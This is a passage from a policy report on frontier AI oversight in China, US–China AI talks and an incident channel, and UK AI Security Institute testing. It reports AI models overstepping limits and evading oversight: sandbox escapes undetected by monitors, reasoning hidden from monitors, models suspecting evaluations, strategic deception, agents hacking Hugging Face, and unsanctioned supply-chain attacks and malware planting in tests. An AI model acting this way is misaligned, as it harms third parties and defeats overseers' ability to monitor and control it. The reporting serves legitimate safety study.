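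The same text lists promoting AI innovation as the first priority. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. If a foreign government proposed talks with Beijing on "AI safety", Beijing might put export controls on the agenda.

Version 3.0 is not mandatory either. In an interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators could still measure companies against it, so developers have some reason to follow it before it becomes law. Measuring compliance will be difficult, however. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to assess the strength of safety guardrails. Another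 contributor to the framework said that under the intended system, companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the assessments and regulators would carry out spot checks.

### A network in place of an institute

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Those institutes had been meeting and running joint tests for over a year without settling whether China would take part. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the launch as an attempt to be included.

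Its members include:

- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- CCID, a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry.

Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, supported it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, called its emergence a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China but expected substantial domestic challenges.

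CnAISDA does not test models itself, although some of its members do, so it is a poor match for CAISI. An agency can sign an agreement with a developer, receive a model under it, protect the results and report them to a minister. CnAISDA's members answer to different universities, local backers and ministries, and none can commit the others. To compare results with China, CAISI would have to choose a member and then find out whether it was allowed to share anything. One candidate, the Beijing Academy, has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since 2025.

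CnAISDA has good relations with the leading Chinese developers, according to Asia Society. Its members have not worked as closely with those companies as CAISI has with American ones, and do not appear to have comparable arrangements for testing models in classified conditions. According to the same briefing, Beijing increasingly conducts AI diplomacy through the United Nations and Chinese-led projects such as the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

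### What Chinese testers have found

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to setting the kind of thresholds that the filing system lacks. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that connects Chinese and foreign researchers. The framework uses two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more restricted release. If it reaches the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

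The same month, the laboratory published tests of recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. A few reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed it for self-replication or strategic deception. For biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line.

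The cyberattack result was soon out of date. By July 2026 Kimi K3 could take over a simulated company network, though not reliably. Concordia AI has recorded a similar change. It launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in July 2026, and in August it reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Such an index is useful for spotting a trend, but a threefold rise does not mean that an attack has become three times as likely.

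CAICT, which is under the industry ministry, launched its own round of safety evaluations in 2026. In January, its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) had warned that testing AI for safety was getting harder and that defences were still exploratory.

None of these lines has legal force. A model that crossed the Shanghai laboratory's red line would alarm Chinese specialists, but the laboratory could not stop its developer from releasing it. The laboratory is more likely to have influence through standards. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a standards group whose vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. AI Safety in China reports that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive and for exploring how countries might recognise each other's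 evaluation results.

### Law and plans in 2026

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January and brought AI into one of China's main technology statutes. They mainly signaled priorities. AI Safety in China interprets them as creating no new binding duties for AI developers and not addressing specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattack. Chinese lawmakers have preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws. A general AI law is on the legislative agenda, but no draft was public as of May, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

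In April, the CAC and four other agencies issued a binding rule on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. It applies to services that offer continuous emotional interaction and strengthens protections for children. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the agencies softened several duties from the earlier draft, making compliance easier for companies.

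Frontier risk is more prominent in the plans for standards. TC260's priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, include risk grading, the safety of AI agents and safety guardrails. If TC260 follows its usual path, some of these will become national standards that regulators can cite. The grading standard matters most here because it could attach a duty to the "extremely serious" level, which is currently only a label.

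### Who could block a dangerous model

No Chinese body can both evaluate a frontier model's dangers and block its release on that basis. Asia Society finds that the work is divided among the CAC, the ministries responsible for industry, science, public security and state security, the economic planning commission and the armed forces. Technical institutes can assess a model but have no authority over its developer, and the agencies that do have authority lack specialised testers.

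The CAC comes closest. It controls the filing system, can call on CNCERT for technical help, and reports to a party commission in which Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, has a senior role, so its warnings could reach the top of the government quickly. China's leaders could probably stop a particular public service tomorrow without a new law or a test result, but they have no routine way of learning which models should worry them.

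Sceptics of China's safety work can point out that the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Sheehan and Singer say that China's binding AI rules exist mainly to control politically sensitive content, and they do not expect this to change. They also judged in 2025 that China was behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks and that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk.

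There is also good evidence that official concern about frontier AI is real. Within two years, TC260 went from a first framework with little on catastrophic risk to detailed descriptions of models deceiving their testers. A government white paper in late 2025 discussed the risk of AI being used with dual-use chemicals, apparently a first for a document directly from the central government, according to AI Safety in China. Seventeen Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks Anthropic's researchers describe.

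The two motives can also support each other. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control, so a government preoccupied with political control has reason to fear one. But so far this concern has led to guidance, voluntary commitments and research, while the compulsory tests still deal mainly with content.

China could narrow that gap with less legal change than the United States would need. TC260 could add a cyberattack or biology test to the filing requirements and set a score above which the CAC would hold a service back, and the CAC already has the procedure to enforce it. Finding enough skilled testers would take longer. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Only a few of them are near the frontier. The CAC would also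 need to extend the test to weights that developers publish for download, because holding back a chatbot in China does not stop people abroad from running a copy of the same model.

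## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024 and their second more than two years later. The two governments have since set up a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. As of mid-November 2026, neither had said publicly which incidents would count or which office would send the warning.

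### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in 2023 to start talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans called the meeting "candid and constructive" and the Chinese described it in similar terms, but it produced no joint statement, shared project or rules. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to setting up the table.

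The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation to the talks, which included officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with domestic AI agencies, including the CAC, in supporting roles. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, by MacCarthy and Schonander at Brookings, describes this as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The Americans wanted to discuss specific dangers, including misuse of AI by China. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been. The Chinese delegation also objected to American restrictions on chips.

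The United States and China both said they wanted to continue the dialogue, but they had no common task that required a second meeting. After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in a broad safety dialogue and concentrated on chips and computing power.

The two governments made one narrow commitment during the Biden years. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both sides affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first formal agreement between the two countries' leaders that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. The statement included no way to check compliance, but it specified which decision must stay with people. Most of the two governments' announcements since then have been vaguer.

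### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, gave Washington a reason to return to the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited it in a CNBC interview around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. He said the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from non-state actors. The two governments can share this aim more easily than most, because criminals and terrorists threaten both of them and neither government has to limit its own programme to oppose them.

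Trump was less sure. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on any while the two countries were competing, though he added that he still wanted some.

On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson formally announced that the two leaders had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not announced one. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and concludes that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Their statements on AI differed in a similar way, with the Chinese government announcing an institution and the Americans talking about guardrails on television. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round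 two*, points out that the leaders signed nothing on AI.

### New York and Washington in September

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue was now in place and might meet again in about two months. The United States, he said, had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent did not explain how the system would work. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI talks as part of the two countries' consultations on trade and the economy.

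Xi then made a state visit to Washington. He urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Late that night, the White House published a list of results that included the dialogue and the incident channel (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026).

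The Chinese government published its own text the next day, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to both texts, the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and the two countries will establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording is so close that the two governments probably negotiated it. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

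The two texts also use different names for the same systems, "Super Intelligence (SI)" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese one. The White House nevertheless said that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "Super Intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither text commits either government to test a model, restrict one or share a test result.

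The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An AI-driven attack on a military network could therefore fall under both the AI channel and the military one, and the published texts do not specify which an official should use.

### Shenzhen and the November round

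Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed super intelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation to control or suppress the technology. Guardrails could range from a shared list of good practices to a ban on certain releases, but Trump's two remarks together suggest they would be little more than a shared list.

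Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later said that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

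These are different commitments. An air-defence system that automatically fires at incoming missiles would break a rule covering any military decision, but might be allowed under a rule covering only major operations. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that an officer takes a few seconds to approve a machine-generated list. The Lima statement is much narrower, but it leaves less room for such arguments.

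The official Chinese accounts confirm neither claim. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither it nor the longer Chinese version, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), mentions guardrails or military decisions. The Chinese version does report that Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", a remark the English version leaves out. Such readouts are selective, so the omissions do not prove that Bessent was wrong. But a foreign official who wanted to hold Beijing to the military understanding would have no Chinese text to cite.

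| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "SI Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| Incident channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails | Trump: at least a minimum, undefined | not in Xinhua's Shenzhen readouts |
| Military decisions | Bessent: a human always involved | not in the readouts, though Xi wants AI under human control |

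It is unclear whether the formal November round of the dialogue took place. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the new body would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, China's Foreign Ministry referred the question to the "competent department" without naming it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). The round was still pending as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen do not mention it. The presidents' own meeting was not a substitute, because it lasted an hour and also covered Taiwan, trade and Iran, which left no time to work out how an alert would operate.

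Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Reuters did not mention an AI item for that meeting. In Shenzhen, the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, which could give the AI dialogue a timetable.

### What an alert would involve

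The incident channel is the most concrete result of the year's diplomacy, and some have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He added that it does not require the two sides to trust each other, because it starts from dangers that threaten both.

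The main danger is a misunderstanding. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Sun works, warns that one government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation by the other. For example, an American company's agents might escape from a test and break into a Chinese port's computers. Chinese investigators might then trace the attack to American servers and find tools as good as an intelligence service's. If Washington told Beijing early that the agents had escaped and gave it the technical details needed to block them, that might prevent retaliation.

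For the channel to work, both sides need to know in advance what triggers a message. Bessent described the trigger in September as incidents that could threaten national security, and in November as serious incidents involving a country's own models. These descriptions could lead to different decisions about an incident like the July hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lim and Kok report that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents carried out the hack autonomously. The November description would seem to require a message to Beijing, because this was plainly a serious incident involving American models. Under the September description, an American official could argue that no message was required because a break-in at a private platform did not threaten anyone's national security.

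Open-weight models complicate this further. If criminals in a third country carry out an attack using a copy of GLM-5.3 on their own machines, Z.ai and the Chinese government may know nothing about it, even though the model is Chinese. A workable rule would probably have to depend more on what a government knows and controls than on where the model came from.

Neither government has publicly named the office that would send or receive messages. This matters because direct lines between the two countries have failed before. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An AI agent can copy itself or move to another network in minutes, so a line that goes unanswered until the next morning would be of little use.

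A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn the other side. Neither the voluntary American arrangements nor China's reliance on researchers to report problems ensures that a developer will notify its government promptly. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was a key missing element. A developer's engineers will usually be the first to know that something has gone wrong, and they may hesitate to tell a regulator who will then tell a rival power.

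The contents of a message are also undefined. A useful message would identify the model, when it escaped or began its attack, which systems it had reached and how to stop it. Each of these details could also give the receiving government intelligence about a weakness in a network or what an unreleased model can do. A very short message would disclose less, but the receiver might then suspect that it was a cover story for a real attack. The receiver would need a technical way to check the claim.

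In their public statements, officials have specified no duty to reply, investigate, shut down the model or report back after an alert. Sun has suggested named contacts, emergency procedures and a scheme for classifying incidents. The classification scheme would help most, because officials could send a minor notice without seeming to announce a disaster. Regular minor notices would also keep the channel in use. Harjani thinks both countries could easily set up the mechanism and mainly doubts whether they will use it well.

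### Expertise and authority

In both countries, the people who understand frontier models work in different places from the people with authority over those models. Most of the officials leading the talks have that authority but not the technical understanding.

Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States, although CAISI's testers work for the Commerce Department and the NSA decides which models the June order covers. He can promise Beijing a prompt warning, but he cannot guarantee that OpenAI or Anthropic will tell him about an incident in time to send one.

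He Lifeng leads for China, and his field is also economics. China's skilled testers work at institutes that have no power over developers, so a scientist in Shanghai who recognises a dangerous result cannot promise that the developer will withhold the model. He Lifeng may have the standing to arrange that, but he would need someone to explain the result to him.

The Geneva talks were difficult because one side sent specialists and the other sent diplomats. Economic officials now lead both delegations, which at least makes the two more alike. AI is therefore discussed alongside tariffs and soybeans, which brings it senior attention but also tempts each side to trade a safety measure for a commercial concession or suspend the AI talks over a tariff dispute.

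Senior Chinese leaders are more involved in AI than the choice of He suggests. Cai Qi, who has a senior role in the party commission above the CAC, attended the Shenzhen meeting with He and Foreign Minister Wang Yi. An alert that reached Cai could lead to quick action. For an alert to reach him, each government would need to pair a technical office with a political one, and all four offices would need to rehearse together. CAISI is the natural technical office for the United States, despite its changes of leadership. China would have to choose one, and its Foreign Ministry's reply in October suggests that it either had not done so or did not want to name it.

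### How much the talks should attempt

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the two sides will discuss ways to test advanced models ahead of their release and to keep people in control of them. Specialists disagree about how far such talks should go.

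MacCarthy and Schonander would confine the dialogue to technical exchange. Testers in both countries have similar problems, such as models that cheat or behave differently when they detect a test, and they could compare methods without handing over a model. A good test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks also teaches people something about how to attack, so testers would have to leave out the most dangerous parts. Technical exchange alone would also not change who decides whether to release a model.

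Matt Sheehan, who has studied Chinese views of AI risk with Singer, favours parallel domestic action, in which each government strengthens its own oversight without a treaty or waiting for the other. This doesn't require trust, because a government that fears losing control of an AI system has reason to act whatever its rival does. Self-interest is a weaker motive when the harm falls abroad. China suffers only part of the harm when foreign criminals misuse a downloadable Chinese model, while a rule against publishing the weights would hurt Chinese companies directly.

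The technology analyst Paul Triolo emphasises crisis management with red lines, meaning limits that both governments would treat as unacceptable to cross. The governments might, for example, rule out autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. Red lines suit the incident channel because crossing one would be an obvious reason to send a message. But officials would have to define each line precisely enough to recognise a breach, and they have not yet defined even "incident" that precisely.

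Chris McGuire, a former White House official, has raised the most demanding possibility, which is limits on what both countries do. Such limits could reduce the danger most but are the hardest to agree on. A cap on capability would affect the United States first because its models are ahead. A cap on computing power set well above China's present supply would restrict American companies and leave Chinese ones room to grow, while a freeze at current levels would lock in the American advantage. Trump said in May that it is difficult to agree on guardrails during a competition, and this applies most to such limits.

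Chinese specialists and officials have also made proposals. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. The Tsinghua centre, where Xiao is deputy director, has also identified biological misuse by small groups or individuals as a danger that would benefit neither country. Bessent made a similar point about non-state actors in May, and this may be the easiest area in which to begin cooperating.

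On 23 October, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). In September, his ministry had supported the dialogue and also called for the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ*, 2026). Trump rejected such global rules in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Chinese government therefore presents the bilateral talks as a step towards wider rules, which Trump opposes even though he takes part in the talks.

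The narrower proposals, technical exchange and crisis management, depend on each other more than participants in the debate suggest. Officials cannot run an incident channel without a shared scale of severity, and they cannot write that scale until testers have compared how they measure a model's abilities. The two efforts would therefore have to start together. Both also need less agreement than mutual constraints do, and a failure would harm each side less.

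### Chips, distillation and export controls

The two governments are trying to cooperate on safety while each restricts what the other can obtain. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new limits as a test of the improved relationship.

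In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds but said that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Chinese officials see these arguments as evidence of a plan to keep their country behind. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees the American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

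Beijing brought up chips in Geneva and will probably keep doing so. If Washington refuses to discuss them, Chinese officials may see little reason to offer anything on testing or release. If it agrees, American critics will say that China is using safety talks to get hardware. This dispute affects the incident channel less than any other part of the agenda, because neither side has to give up chips to warn the other about an escaped model.

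Distillation has caused a more direct quarrel. On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent met He, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the charge groundless. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, as Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The accusation concerns safety as well as commerce, because a developer that distils a closed American model can publish the result as open weights, which anyone can strip of safeguards. Testers could examine how dangerous abilities spread this way without first settling whether the companies broke any rules, though the accused companies would have little reason to help.

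China has begun building its own export controls. On 16 October, its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign users' access to them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

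Beijing has lacked a legal means of stopping a dangerous model's weights from leaving the country, and the draft could provide one. It could also make joint testing harder, because a Chinese developer might need an export licence to send American testers an unreleased model. American export law presents a similar obstacle to sending American models to Chinese testers. If Bessent's plan to discuss assessment before deployment leads to any shared work, each government will probably have to test its own companies' models and describe the results to the other.

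## The UK AI Security Institute and the network of national testing bodies

UK AISI tests American frontier models before their release, although no British law entitles it to see them. The United States and China do not give each other this kind of access. Britain also coordinates a network of ten national testing bodies that try to make their tests comparable.

### How Britain got access to American models

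At the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other large companies signed a non-binding agreement to let partner governments evaluate their models before release, according to Tech Monitor. Governments need people who know how to test models to do this, and Britain hired them quickly. UK AISI hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, according to its progress reports. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

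UK AISI now has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. People with this background know what to ask a developer for, but some of the institute's leaders are now judging their former employers.

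In April 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The agreement led to joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Separately, UK AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. By July 2026 it was also attacking the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, to find out what those systems miss.

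### A tester without legal powers

In 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the voluntary agreements were working but needed a legally binding element for leading developers. He promised a bill that would also make the institute independent of its department. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned legislation, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). UK AISI is still part of a government department.

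The government took a different route in October, when it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that British law lacks several safeguards, including statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, controls on models that companies use only internally, and a power to stop a dangerous model.

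On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China, and that rules made by Britain alone could restrict its access to overseas technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

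Reynolds's position can be reconciled with the October clause. A discretionary power would let the government test a model that worried it, while a mandatory regime would require a test of every model above some threshold. But a foreign developer might see little difference, and Britain would struggle to enforce either against a company with no staff or customers in the country.

### The Zero Energy tests

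UK AISI published its most striking cyber result on 1 December 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that the institute later used for Kimi K3. UK AISI reported that the model completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps. The network was weakly defended and was built with a path for the attacker, so a sceptic could say the result showed little about real companies.

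The institute then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by the institute's cyber team, describes a company network with no intentionally planted route to compromise, so a model had to find an unintended way in.

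The institute tested three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

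GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. By the same binomial calculation as for Kimi K3, its true success rate could be as low as about 74%, so even on a cautious reading it usually succeeds. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the team had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

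Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company because it had no active defenders and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the results do not reflect how the models behave when their safeguards are working, as in public use.

A pre-release test can leave little time to act on its findings. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it a few days later, and the results became public on 1 December. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, and the institute said its findings supported that rating. If the two had disagreed, British officials would have had only days to persuade the company and no legal means of delaying the release.

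### Models that are harder to monitor

A day later, UK AISI published a study of monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning, or both, and to try to stop it before it does harm. In May the institute had warned that this kind of oversight could weaken. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, have since tracked it in pre-release tests and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

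Written reasoning helps a monitor only if the model needs to write it. To measure how much models can do without it, the researchers gave them mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, notes that both times are estimates of difficulty. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

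In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. If it refused equally often in the weakest one, it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

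The 45% therefore measures what models can do when instructed, and the study has no figures on how often they try to evade monitors in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes the tests harder to trust, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Testers who can see only a model's answers will find this increasingly hard to detect, so they will need more from developers, including raw reasoning text and versions without safeguards.

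### What the access depends on

Developers have practical reasons to cooperate with the institute. Its experts test their models and monitors by attacking them, and if a government agrees that a model is dangerous, that can support a company's own decision to restrict it. Developers have also tolerated unwelcome findings. On 28 September UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, and OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it in November.

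There are signs, however, that the institute limits what it publishes in exchange for early access to models. The newest model in the monitoring study appears only under the code name DERWENT, and the institute has not disclosed who made it. DERWENT escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. Anonymity probably helps the institute get models early, but it also prevents other governments that read the study from knowing which developer to contact.

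The institute also has to contain the models it borrows. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. One had faked identities to plant malware (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). An earlier warning came in April, when an open-source agent in one of the institute's sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it and inferred a human operator's identity. In October the institute described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A developer that lends out a model without safeguards shares the blame if it escapes, so another such incident could reduce the institute's access to models even without a change in government policy.

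The American government could also cut off British testers' access to a model in a day, whatever the developer wanted, as its export order of June 2026 showed. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On its face this covered British officials, and in any case Anthropic disabled both models. It is unclear whether UK AISI lost access in June or received an exemption, but any interruption was temporary, since the institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release that autumn.

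### The Network and its change of name

Most countries cannot negotiate access as Britain has, but the Network lets some of them share methods and occasionally run a joint test. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although it created CnAISDA partly as a counterpart to these bodies. Britain supplements the Network with separate agreements, including one with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement the next month with Germany, which is not itself a member.

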